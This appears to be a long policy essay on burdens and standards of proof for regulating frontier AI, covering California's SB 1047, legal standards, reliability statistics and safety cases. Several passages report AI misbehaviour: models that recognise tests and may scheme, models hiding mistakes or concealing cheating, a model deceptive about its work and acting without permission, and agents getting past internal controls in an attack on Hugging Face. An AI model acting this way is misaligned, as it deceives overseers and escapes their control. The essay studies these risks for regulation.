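Whether a company followed its own framework is the easiest proposition to check, because an official can compare the company's conduct with the document without judging whether the model is dangerous. But the company wrote the document. A promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, and a company that makes more precise promises than its rivals gives the regulator more to enforce against it. Requiring an adequate framework helps only if the law also states what the framework must achieve. If "adequate" means keeping the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, the requirement is close to a numerical limit.

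Someone also has to check the proof. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis of a later bill on frontier developers, reports that a requirement for independent audits from 2030 was removed from that bill in response to opponents' concerns.

### How the standard can reverse the order

The order of this list depends to a surprising extent on the standard of proof. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, who applies a limit of 1 in 10,000, is certain that a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe this year. She is then 99% confident that it will not cause one.

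Suppose a regulator is certain that a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the law requires the developer to make her 95% confident that there will be no catastrophe, the developer has succeeded. If the developer must instead prove that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, it has failed under any standard of proof, because she is certain that the risk is a hundred times higher. And if the law only requires "no catastrophe" to be more likely than not, she would have to approve even a model with a 49% chance of causing one.

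"No catastrophe will occur" is the hardest proposition to prove only when the standard of proof is close to certainty. Most people who propose or attack it presumably have such a standard in mind, but a court that applied its ordinary civil standard would turn it into a very weak rule. It is safer to state the tolerable risk as a number in the proposition, and to use the standard of proof for doubt about whether the model stays within that limit.

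### How California changed both choices

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, went through three versions of the developer's burden of proof in the seven months before the legislature passed it in August 2024. The revisions changed what developers had to show as well as how surely they had to show it, though commentators mostly described them as a softening of the standard.

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February, required a developer to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination" before training a very large model. To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or "may come close to possessing" one, after allowing for "a reasonable margin for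 safety" and for modifications after training. Hazardous capabilities included giving significant help with weapons that cause mass casualties or with cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out.

That is hard to prove, because a model with a dangerous ability would not have qualified even with excellent safeguards. But a developer that could not make the determination could still have trained its model if it took on further duties, such as cybersecurity, a means of shutting the model down and a written safety protocol, and if no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The determination was therefore required only for an exemption from most of the duties, and critics who treated it as a requirement for building models at all were mistaken. The April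 text in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made this clearer by renaming the determination a "limited duty exemption" while keeping the same test. Clymer and colleagues called the original requirement "nebulous" because it left open what evidence would satisfy it.

By June the test for the exemption had become "reasonable assurance" that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor would come close to having one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) then proposed removing the exemption altogether. Every covered developer would have to write a protocol that gave reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". Reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but the definition set no lower limit. The claim to be proved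 had also become considerably weaker, because a developer with a dangerous but well-guarded model could now argue that the remaining risk was reasonable.

In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, gave the reason on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors: models can behave unexpectedly, and developers cannot foresee every harm. He defined reasonable care as the care that "a reasonable person would have taken in that situation". The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), contains no definition. It refers to the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", and lists four considerations as "relevant but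 not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

The two least demanding propositions in the list above, that the framework is adequate and that the developer complies with it, serve here as evidence for a slightly more demanding one, which seems sensible.

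The August amendment replaced assurance, which describes how confident someone should be in a result, with care, which describes conduct. It therefore changed what had to be proved as well as how surely, and left the required degree of confidence to the general law. In a civil action by the Attorney General, the court would presumably have asked whether the developer had more likely than not been careless.

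As well as requiring reasonable care, the final bill separately forbade release if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Under its wording, a developer could take all reasonable care and still violate that ban. The ban would rarely have led to a penalty before something went wrong, because the final version let the Attorney General recover civil penalties from developers only for violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety.

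Opponents of the bill had claimed that developers would need to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of their models would cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the bill expressly disclaimed that degree of certainty, and suggests that the misreading helped to get "reasonable assurance" removed. It concludes that replacing this standard with "reasonable care" probably meant less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. That seems right, though courts have no experience of applying it to frontier models. Although the critics misread the bill, a developer that read it correctly would still not have known whether it needed 60% confidence or 99%.

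In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, and did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not discuss the reasonable care requirement, so the veto is weak evidence about whether it was too strict or too lenient.

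### Three standards and a prediction of danger

American courts mainly use three standards of proof. In most civil cases the party with the burden must show that its claim is more likely true than not, a standard lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. In criminal cases the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Between the two is "clear and convincing" evidence, which courts have required for allegations of fraud and, in a slightly stronger form, for deportation.

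The U.S. Supreme Court explained how to choose between standards of proof in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington had been arrested for threatening his mother, and she petitioned to have him confined indefinitely in a state mental hospital. He admitted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous. Two psychiatrists testified that he was. The trial judge told the jury to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence". Addington wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough.

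Chief Justice Burger wrote that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the two sides. In a dispute about money, society has little stake in who wins, so the parties share that risk about equally. Burger concluded that a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard for confinement, because a person facing it stands to lose much more than the state does and should not have to share the risk equally.

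The Court rejected proof beyond reasonable doubt as too high a standard and settled on clear and convincing evidence. Its reasoning matters a good deal for AI. Proof beyond reasonable doubt suits "specific, knowable facts", such as whether the accused committed the act. Whether someone is dangerous depends on how experts interpret the facts, and Burger doubted that a state could ever prove it beyond reasonable doubt. If the law required that, people who badly needed treatment would go without it.

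A reviewer of a frontier model also has to rely on expert interpretation to predict danger. Burger's first argument supports requiring more than a preponderance of the evidence when the public stands to lose much more than the developer. His second suggests that a developer may be unable to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt, however safe its model is. Legislators who choose that standard may in effect be choosing a ban. Any who want a ban would do better to enact one openly.

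A stricter standard of proof protects whichever side does not carry the burden. If a regulator had to show by clear and convincing evidence that a model was dangerous, a larger number of dangerous models would reach the public than if a preponderance of the evidence were enough. A drafter who copies "clear and convincing" from one bill into another should check which side carries the burden in each.

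Nobody knows how much the labels for standards of proof affect decisions. Burger attached no percentages to the standards, admitted that no directly relevant studies showed how jurors understood them, and suspected that people understood the middle one least. A specialist regulator could do better than a jury because its reviewers could record how confident they were and later compare that with what happened. They could do this at least for intermediate questions, such as whether a safeguard would withstand a month of attacks.

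### Reasonable assurance at a nuclear plant

"Reasonable assurance" has a longer history in American nuclear licensing, where it has worked for years without a numerical threshold. A dispute over the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey tested whether it should have one.

AmerGen, the owner, applied to run the plant for twenty years beyond April 2009. Part of the steel liner around the reactor had corroded where leaking water dampened the sand against it. The sand had since been removed and the steel coated with epoxy, but six citizens' groups argued that AmerGen's plan for monitoring the liner was too weak. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2009), the agency's licensing board divided their complaint into seven challenges and admitted one, on whether AmerGen would measure the steel's thickness often enough.

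One dispute was over whether "reasonable assurance" meant 95% confidence. In December 2007 the board found that AmerGen had demonstrated that its schedule of measurements, together with the rest of its programme, gave reasonable assurance that the liner would keep the necessary safety margin (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007). The finding contains no percentage. The Commission let the decision stand. A letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) used the same phrase for the whole twenty years, again without giving a figure for that conclusion.

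A law that requires "95% confidence" has to say whether it means the margin of error on a measurement or the reviewer's confidence in the whole conclusion. Engineers can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the thickness of a steel plate from repeated measurements, but the interval does not show whether the plate is thick enough. That also depends on the capacity reduction factor, an allowance for the way real shells are weaker than ideal ones. General Electric's 1991 study of the liner used a factor of 0.340, and Sandia National Laboratories later used 0.207. The citizens' groups argued that General Electric's choice understated the required thickness by more than a tenth of an inch, but the board refused to hear the argument because the groups had raised it too late. Even perfect measurements of the liner's thickness would not have settled which factor was right.

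In the nuclear case, the Commission could also check the liner against the safety code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, and the board had only to decide the narrow question of how often to measure it. SB 1047 used the same two words for a much broader question, in a field with no comparable code. In that setting, a vague standard gives a reviewer much more discretion and a developer much less idea of what to prepare.

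### Asking for scientific consensus

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all mental tasks) until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably.

This makes the default outcome very clear, since the prohibition continues if scientists are silent or divided. It is much less clear how sure anyone must be, because scientists can reach a consensus without being confident. If a hundred scientists each thought there was a 60% chance of success, they would all agree that success was more likely than not. If ninety were instead 99.9% confident of success and ten thought disaster was likely, the average confidence would be far higher but the consensus would be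 weaker. A drafter would need to specify what the scientists must agree on, how sure each must be, and how many may dissent.

Somebody would also have to decide who counts as a scientist for this purpose. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, so including them would risk bias, but excluding them would lose much of the expertise.

Unlike approval by a single reviewer, a consensus test is hard for a developer to satisfy by persuading one official. As a political demand, it is also easier to explain than a probability. But it probably works better as a condition for lifting a general ban, which might happen once, than for deciding on dozens of individual models a year.

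### What the cost formula assumes

The formula in the previous section turns Burger's idea about sharing the risk of error into a numerical threshold. A model should be released only when the reviewer's confidence that it is safe, q, is above L / (L + D), where L is the loss from wrongly releasing it and D is the loss from wrongly refusing it. The ordinary civil standard is therefore right only when the two errors are equally bad.

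The formula assumes that the reviewer can only approve or reject the model. Often she could also allow a small trial first or wait a month for another test, and either might be better than approving or rejecting the model outright. The formula also treats all unsafe models as equally harmful, although slightly exceeding a limit is very different from exceeding it a thousandfold.

Another assumption is that her confidence is well founded. If only 95% of the models she is 99% sure about are actually safe, a 99% standard will let through five times as many unsafe models as the legislature intended. This is a serious problem in a new field, where she will have had few chances to learn whether she is overconfident.

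Finally, the formula only compares averages. It treats a 1 in 100 chance of a million deaths as equal to ten thousand certain deaths, and it adds up harms and benefits without regard to who gets them. Someone who thinks people have a right to refuse a risk to themselves, whatever the benefit to others, will not accept a standard derived this way.

### What different standards leave behind

Return to the yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, and suppose for simplicity that there are only two possibilities. Either the model just meets the limit, or it breaches it and carries a yearly risk of 1 in 100. The reviewer's overall estimate of the risk is the average of the two, weighted by her confidence q that the model meets the limit:

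q × 1/10,000 + (1 − q) × 1/100

At 51% confidence this comes to 0.0051% + 0.49%, or about 0.50%. The other standards work the same way.

| Confidence that the limit is met | Expected yearly risk | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | about 0.50% | about 50 times |
| 95% | about 0.06% | about 6 times |
| 99% | about 0.02% | about twice |

If a legislature enacted this limit with the ordinary civil standard, a model that only just passed would carry an expected risk of about 1 in 200, not the 1 in 10,000 that the legislature might believe it had secured. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the model breaches the limit, so raising the standard of proof would reduce it a great deal, while tightening the limit to 1 in a million would hardly reduce it.

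How much a higher confidence requirement helps depends on how far a model might exceed the risk limit. If a model in breach carried a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, 51% confidence would leave an expected risk of about 0.05%, or five times the limit instead of fifty. The expected risk therefore depends more on how dangerous the model is if the safety case is wrong than on the confidence level in the statute, and that danger is the hardest thing for the reviewer to estimate.

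A drafter could avoid some of this by applying the limit to the expected risk itself. If a compliant model carried only 1 in 100,000 and a breaching one still carried 1 in 100, the reviewer would need to be about 99.1% confident before the average fell below 1 in 10,000. (What evidence could produce confidence like that is the subject of the next section.)

The same example shows why people disagree so much about L. L is the net harm expected from releasing a model that breaches the limit, which is a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe, less whatever good the model does. It is easy to mistake L for the harm of a catastrophe itself, but most such models would get through any given year without causing one. Likewise, D is the good that a compliant model would have done, less its 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe. With these values, the formula reduces to releasing the model if a year of its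 use is worth more than the expected risk of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do.

If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the right standard is 99% for a model whose use is worth about $200 million a year, 95% for one worth about $600 million, and 51% for one worth about $5 billion. By the formula, a model worth more than $10 billion a year should be released even if it is certain to breach the limit. Supporters of strict standards may find that absurd, but to reject it they would have to dispute one of the inputs or the method itself.

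The example's benefit and cost are both open to dispute. The relevant benefit is only what the model adds to the models people already have, which may be a small part of its revenue. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, at $10 million per life, it would cost 80,000 times as much as in the example, and a 99% standard would suit only a model worth about $16 trillion a year. Even that cost leaves out future generations, whose loss some philosophers would count as far larger and others would hardly count at all. No reviewer can resolve this while reading a safety case, so a legislature should fix the standard in the statute rather than leave each reviewer to infer one from her own view of the stakes.

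## Checking whether developers can meet the burden

If a legislature requires 99% confidence that a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, and no developer can supply that evidence with present methods, the rule will stop every model it covers, including the safe ones. How close developers are to supplying the evidence depends on how capable the model is and on exactly what the statute requires them to prove.

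### How much testing can prove

The obvious way to show that something rarely fails is to try it many times. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, independently of the other uses. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the chance of at least one failure in n uses as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ.

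A tester with a clean record can ask how large p could be before the record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the answer is the value of p at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to p = 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To support a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 uses with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A limit of 1 in a million requires about 3 million. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the 30,000 to about 46,000. If the model fails once, 95% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 limit requires about 47,000 trials in all.

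The 95% describes the evidence, as it did with the measurements at Oyster Creek. It is not the reviewer's confidence that the model is within the limit, which also depends on what she believed before the test. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that someone who starts with no view about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. She could finish that test believing that the program will probably run for a million hours only if she had more or less believed it at the start.

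Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered aircraft software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that only just met this requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Even with ten thousand copies running at once, a tester would expect to wait 114 years for one failure. Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. Frontier models are at the opposite extreme because people use them constantly.

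Cheaper computing has since removed part of the difficulty. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but point out that the doubts then shift to whether the test set-up is trustworthy and whether the answers are marked correctly. Marking is often the harder part for an AI model. Only experts can judge whether an answer about virology would help someone to make a pathogen, and testers cannot responsibly check by following the instructions.

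Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and that running the repaired program for a long time again seems to be the only way to become confident in it. A developer that retrains its model after a failure therefore can't simply carry over the 29,000 earlier clean trials.

### Turning a rate per use into a yearly risk

A limit on failures per use can sound much stricter than it is. Civil airliners must meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years.

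The multiplication is larger for AI models. Suppose people use a model a billion times a year and every failure is a catastrophe. A failure rate of 1 in a million would mean about a thousand catastrophes a year. To keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need a failure rate below 1 in 10 trillion, and by the 3/n rule, showing that takes 30 trillion trials without a failure. However many people use the model, meeting this target requires testing about 30,000 years' worth of use.

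This is too harsh in one respect, since most failures would not be catastrophes. A model might explain a dangerous procedure to thousands of curious students before it reached one person with the means and the intention to carry it out. So the yearly risk is roughly

number of uses × chance of a failure × chance that a failure leads to catastrophe.

Suppose one failure in a hundred million leads to a catastrophe. With a billion uses a year, the developer then needs a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, which it could feasibly support with 300,000 clean trials. If one failure in ten thousand leads to a catastrophe, the developer needs 3 billion clean trials. Which figure is right depends on how many people want to cause mass death, what else they would need and who might stop them, and a developer cannot learn any of that by testing its model.

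### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of one another. A developer can come reasonably close to meeting both assumptions for ordinary mistakes, such as a model giving the wrong dose of a medicine, by sampling from real conversations, but both assumptions fail for misuse and loss of control.

A terrorist chooses his prompts deliberately. If he finds a way around the safeguards, he can use it every time and post it online, after which the failure rate for anyone who copies him may be close to 100%. A developer could have 30,000 conversations with ordinary customers without a failure and learn almost nothing about this risk. Developers therefore hire red teams to attack the model, but these attacks are not a random sample of what real attackers will do either. Clymer and colleagues note that the testers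 may put less effort into finding weaknesses than all the users put together. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software, arguing that a product's reliability depends on its environment. They knew of no way to predict from tests in one environment how reliable a product would be in another.

Loss of control is harder still, because the model itself may be able to distinguish a test from real use. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) describes scheming as an AI system hiding its true capabilities and objectives while covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. If a scheming model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a clean record is just as likely from a scheming model as from an honest one, so it gives the reviewer no reason to change her mind. The trials are also not independent, because every copy of the model has the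 same weights, so 30,000 runs provide less evidence than 30,000 independent trials would.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend that developers track whether their models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking models that do so too often, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Suppose that a model recognises nine tests in ten. Only 3,000 of its 30,000 clean trials then show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the limit they support rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Even that limit is generous, because the tester has to know which 3,000 trials those were, and the tests the model failed to recognise may have been the ones with the least at stake.

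Testers can sometimes detect unsafe behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan out. This evidence may be getting harder to obtain. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants monitorability to come first among the things developers must demonstrate, because models become harder to track as they become more capable. Training can also reduce monitorability, so OpenAI's guidelines advise against letting automated graders see a model's reasoning, which could teach the model to evade monitors.

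In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of AI misbehaviour, including models that hid mistakes from users and an unreleased model that wrote instructions to conceal cheating. The company warned that the reports do not show how often such things happen, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. A reviewer therefore knows that models sometimes conceal what they have done, but cannot calculate a failure rate from these reports.

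Unfavourable results are easier to interpret than favourable ones. OpenAI scrapped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model that same month. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and continued tasks without asking permission. The model is unlikely to have faked those failures, but if it had passed the same tests, a reviewer would have had to ask whether it was only pretending to be honest.

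### Four reasons to believe a model is safe

Clean test results alone cannot show a reviewer that a model meets a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, so the developer must also give her reasons to expect that the model is safe. Clymer and colleagues sort these reasons into four types and illustrate them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer claims | Effect of growing capability |
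|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Fails once the model has a dangerous ability |
| Control | The robber is in jail | The model could not cause one under the restrictions in place | Weakens as the model gets better at evading them |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The model could cause one but will not | Gets harder to check as people struggle to evaluate the model's work |
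| Deference | The head of the security service says it is safe | Credible AI advisers judge the model safe | Needs advisers that are both very capable and proven honest |

Inability is the easiest to support. A red team lists ways the model could cause a catastrophe, then designs harmless proxy tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do, such as answering questions about bioweapons or spotting flaws in a login system. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of the tasks, in case it has the ability but does not show it. If the model still fails by a wide margin, it probably can't carry out the real plans. Clymer and colleagues rated this kind of evidence strong on practicality and the confidence it could give, but weak on whether it would keep working as models improve, because a model that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably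 be able to do some of the dangerous tasks too.

In March 2024 they could write that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe in any plausible setting. A leading developer can no longer rely on that argument, at least for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The argument still suits smaller models, and dangers that even the best models are far from being able to cause.

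Control is the natural replacement, and OpenAI already depends on it. The company writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on security and on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. It cuts its research clusters off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a sensible test, but it is reliable only if those models use their full ability and the next model is not much better at escaping. Control also stops working once the developer publishes the model's weights.

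In the July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got past internal controls and coordinated their actions. OpenAI concluded that it should not depend on sandboxes alone, and it now uses several layers of protection. If two layers each miss 1 attack in 100, it is usually wrong to claim that only 1 in 10,000 gets through both, because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, the layers may not fail independently. In experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, having several versions helped much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for everybody. Similarly, an attack subtle enough to get past one monitor is more likely than most to get past the next.

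Developers can hardly support the other two arguments yet. To show that a model is trustworthy, a developer has to account for rare inputs that its tests never included, and for the possibility that the model is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expected that ruling this out would take fundamental research advances. Deference requires someone to have shown that the AI advisers are trustworthy, so it can't help a developer that has failed to show this about its main model. Clymer and colleagues also expected developers to move through the four types in the order of the table as models improved, which means giving up the best-supported arguments first.

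### Confidence in the whole argument

A reviewer can be confident in each step of a long argument and still have considerable doubt about its conclusion. The standard inability argument in *Safety Cases* has six premises. If the reviewer is 95% confident of each, and her doubts about them are unrelated, she should be only about 74% confident that all six are true (0.95⁶). To be 99% confident that all six are true, she would need to be about 99.8% confident of each. A false premise would mean that the developer had not proved the model safe in this way, not that the model was dangerous.

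A developer might also appeal to its record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this too. Someone who begins with no view about a method and sees it succeed n times out of n should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, this is 11/12, or about 92%, which is well short of 99%. The formula also assumes that the eleventh model is of the same kind as the first ten, but the developer built it to do things the earlier models could not. Adding good test results to a good record helps, but Littlewood and Strigini thought the improvement would not be dramatic.

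There is also no agreed method for deciding how confident a reviewer should be at the end of a review. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". Older industries have not solved the problem for software either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing while recognising that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

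OpenAI has as much reason as anyone to claim that it can make a rigorous safety case, but it does not claim this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It treats real safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. The guidelines do not cover how people use a model after that stage, so even a perfect case of this kind would not settle whether the developer should release the model.

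### Paper safety

A reviewer who cannot check whether a model is safe may end up checking whether the document is complete. The standard warning is the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the disaster, called the result "paper safety". He reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed all along that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

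Clymer and colleagues draw on his proposal to turn safety cases into "risk cases" so that reviewers would look for ways the system could fail. They propose that outside experts write a risk case against each developer's safety case, and that the two sides reply to each other before the regulator decides. Regulators might have to pay for this so that as much expert effort goes into finding flaws as into writing the safety case.

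OpenAI has adopted a version of the same idea, according to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case must write a dissent looking for holes in it, and the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of safety and research, any of whom can stop the run. This is much better than letting the group review its own case, but the dissenter and the leaders all work for a company that wants the run to go ahead. Their power to stop it may not be enough, since the Nimrod's reviewers could also have said no and did not.

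A persuasive burden gives some protection against paper safety, because the regulator can reject a long file that leaves her in doubt. Under an evidential burden, a long file may be enough. But a regulator who cannot judge the contents might approve the file anyway, and then the persuasive burden would mostly lead developers to write longer files.

### Whether the burden is a ban in disguise

Critics of a duty to prove safety often say that it amounts to a ban. They argue that nobody knows what a proof of safety for a frontier model would look like, so a regulator that applied the rule literally would have to refuse every model. Otherwise, it would accept something easier, perhaps thousands of pages that only large companies can afford to write, or proof of some narrow fact that has little to do with safety.

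If developers must show with 99% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, the first half of this argument looks right for the most capable models. It is much weaker for a model that fails every proxy task by a wide margin. So the burden could easily stop work at the frontier, but it would not ban AI development in general.

Some supporters would reply that they want a ban. Miotti, for example, would allow no development above his danger threshold until regulators are convinced. A conditional ban differs from an ordinary one because a developer can work towards lifting it, but only if somebody could conceivably meet the condition. A drafter can check this by trying to describe evidence that would satisfy the regulator.

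Developers already impose conditional bans on themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its proposal would require every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. It is hard to call such a condition absurd in principle when a leading developer asks for it. But OpenAI has been deciding for itself what counts as enough evidence, and a company may accept a condition that it controls while objecting to the same condition if a regulator controlled it.

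Another reply is that the law can ask for something narrower, which developers can prove. This largely works, but the critics' complaint about narrow facts still applies, so the regulator has to be able to explain why the narrow fact makes a catastrophe less likely. Proof that a model never produces racial slurs, for example, would be no use against catastrophic risk. It would be very useful to have proof that a model still cannot plan a cyberattack after its developer has trained it to do so, at least until somebody found a better way to bring out the ability.

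The inability to prove safety can also be seen as useful information. Littlewood and Strigini take this view of engineering in general. If a careful analysis shows only limited grounds for confidence in a system before anyone uses it, they regard this as "a benefit, not a defect" of the analysis. On this view, a method that reveals how little anyone knows does not treat the developer unfairly.

A developer's failure to prove a model safe leaves people unsure whether it is safe, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model is more likely to be dangerous. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and developers can prove safety for 60% of safe models and, by mistake, for 20% of dangerous ones. A model that fails then has about an 18% chance of being dangerous, up from 10%, so the failure is a warning. Now suppose methods are so poor that only 1% of either kind can pass. A model that fails is still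 10% likely to be dangerous, so the failure gives the reviewer no new reason to hold it back, though the harm a mistake could do may be reason enough. For frontier models, current methods are probably closer to the second case than the first.

### What a developer could prove now

The six propositions set out earlier differ greatly in how provable they are. These are rough judgments for late 2026 and assume the regulator has access to the developer's records and can run its own tests.

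| Proposition | Model far from dangerous abilities | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe will occur, to near certainty | No | No |
| Yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, at 99% confidence | Perhaps, by an inability argument | No |
| Every reasonably practicable measure taken | Mostly | Partly, since experts disagree about which measures work and what they are worth |
| Reasonable care taken | Yes | Often, at the ordinary civil standard |
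| Framework adequate | Only if the law says what it must achieve | Only if the law says what it must achieve, and not if that is the yearly limit |
| Own framework followed | Yes, with good records | Yes, with good records |

A frontier developer can also prove some technical facts that are more informative than a record of following its own rules. It can show that the model failed a named set of tasks after training on human demonstrations, that a particular red team with a stated budget did not get past the safeguards in a month, or that the computers used for training have no live internet connection. If 30,000 trials on a fair sample of last month's conversations produce no forbidden answers, it can show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations of that kind produce one.

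None of these facts gives a yearly risk by itself, so somebody has to decide whether they are enough. Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest options when nobody can demonstrate that a system meets a safety requirement. People can use the system with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, do without it, or set a less demanding requirement, at least at first. They thought a decision to relax the requirement should be made openly, as a social and political judgment about acceptable risk, rather than by overstating what the technical evidence proves.

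## Placing the burden at licensing

A licensing law bans an activity until a regulator permits it. Under such a law, a developer that cannot convince the regulator that its frontier model is safe has to withhold it, and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. The developer also loses revenue while it waits for a decision. If a model would bring in $10 million a day, a ninety-day review costs the developer up to $900 million in sales, even if the model turns out to be safe.

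The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale call this arrangement "unlawfulness by default" in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022). They would make some AI developers prove that their systems are not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that their purposes and legal basis are legitimate. These requirements mostly address harms to individuals, but a legislature could use the same structure for catastrophic risk if it added a risk limit and a standard of proof.

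It would have to supply both, because a licence can be very easy to get, as with a fishing licence, which usually requires only a fee. How much a licensing law demands also depends on details that look procedural, such as what happens when the regulator misses a deadline.

### What needs a licence

The simplest trigger for requiring a licence is release, because by then there is a finished model to test. But a release licence does not cover training or internal use. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points to evidence that models can reach dangerous capability thresholds while only their developers are using them. A release licence would not have covered the tests during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

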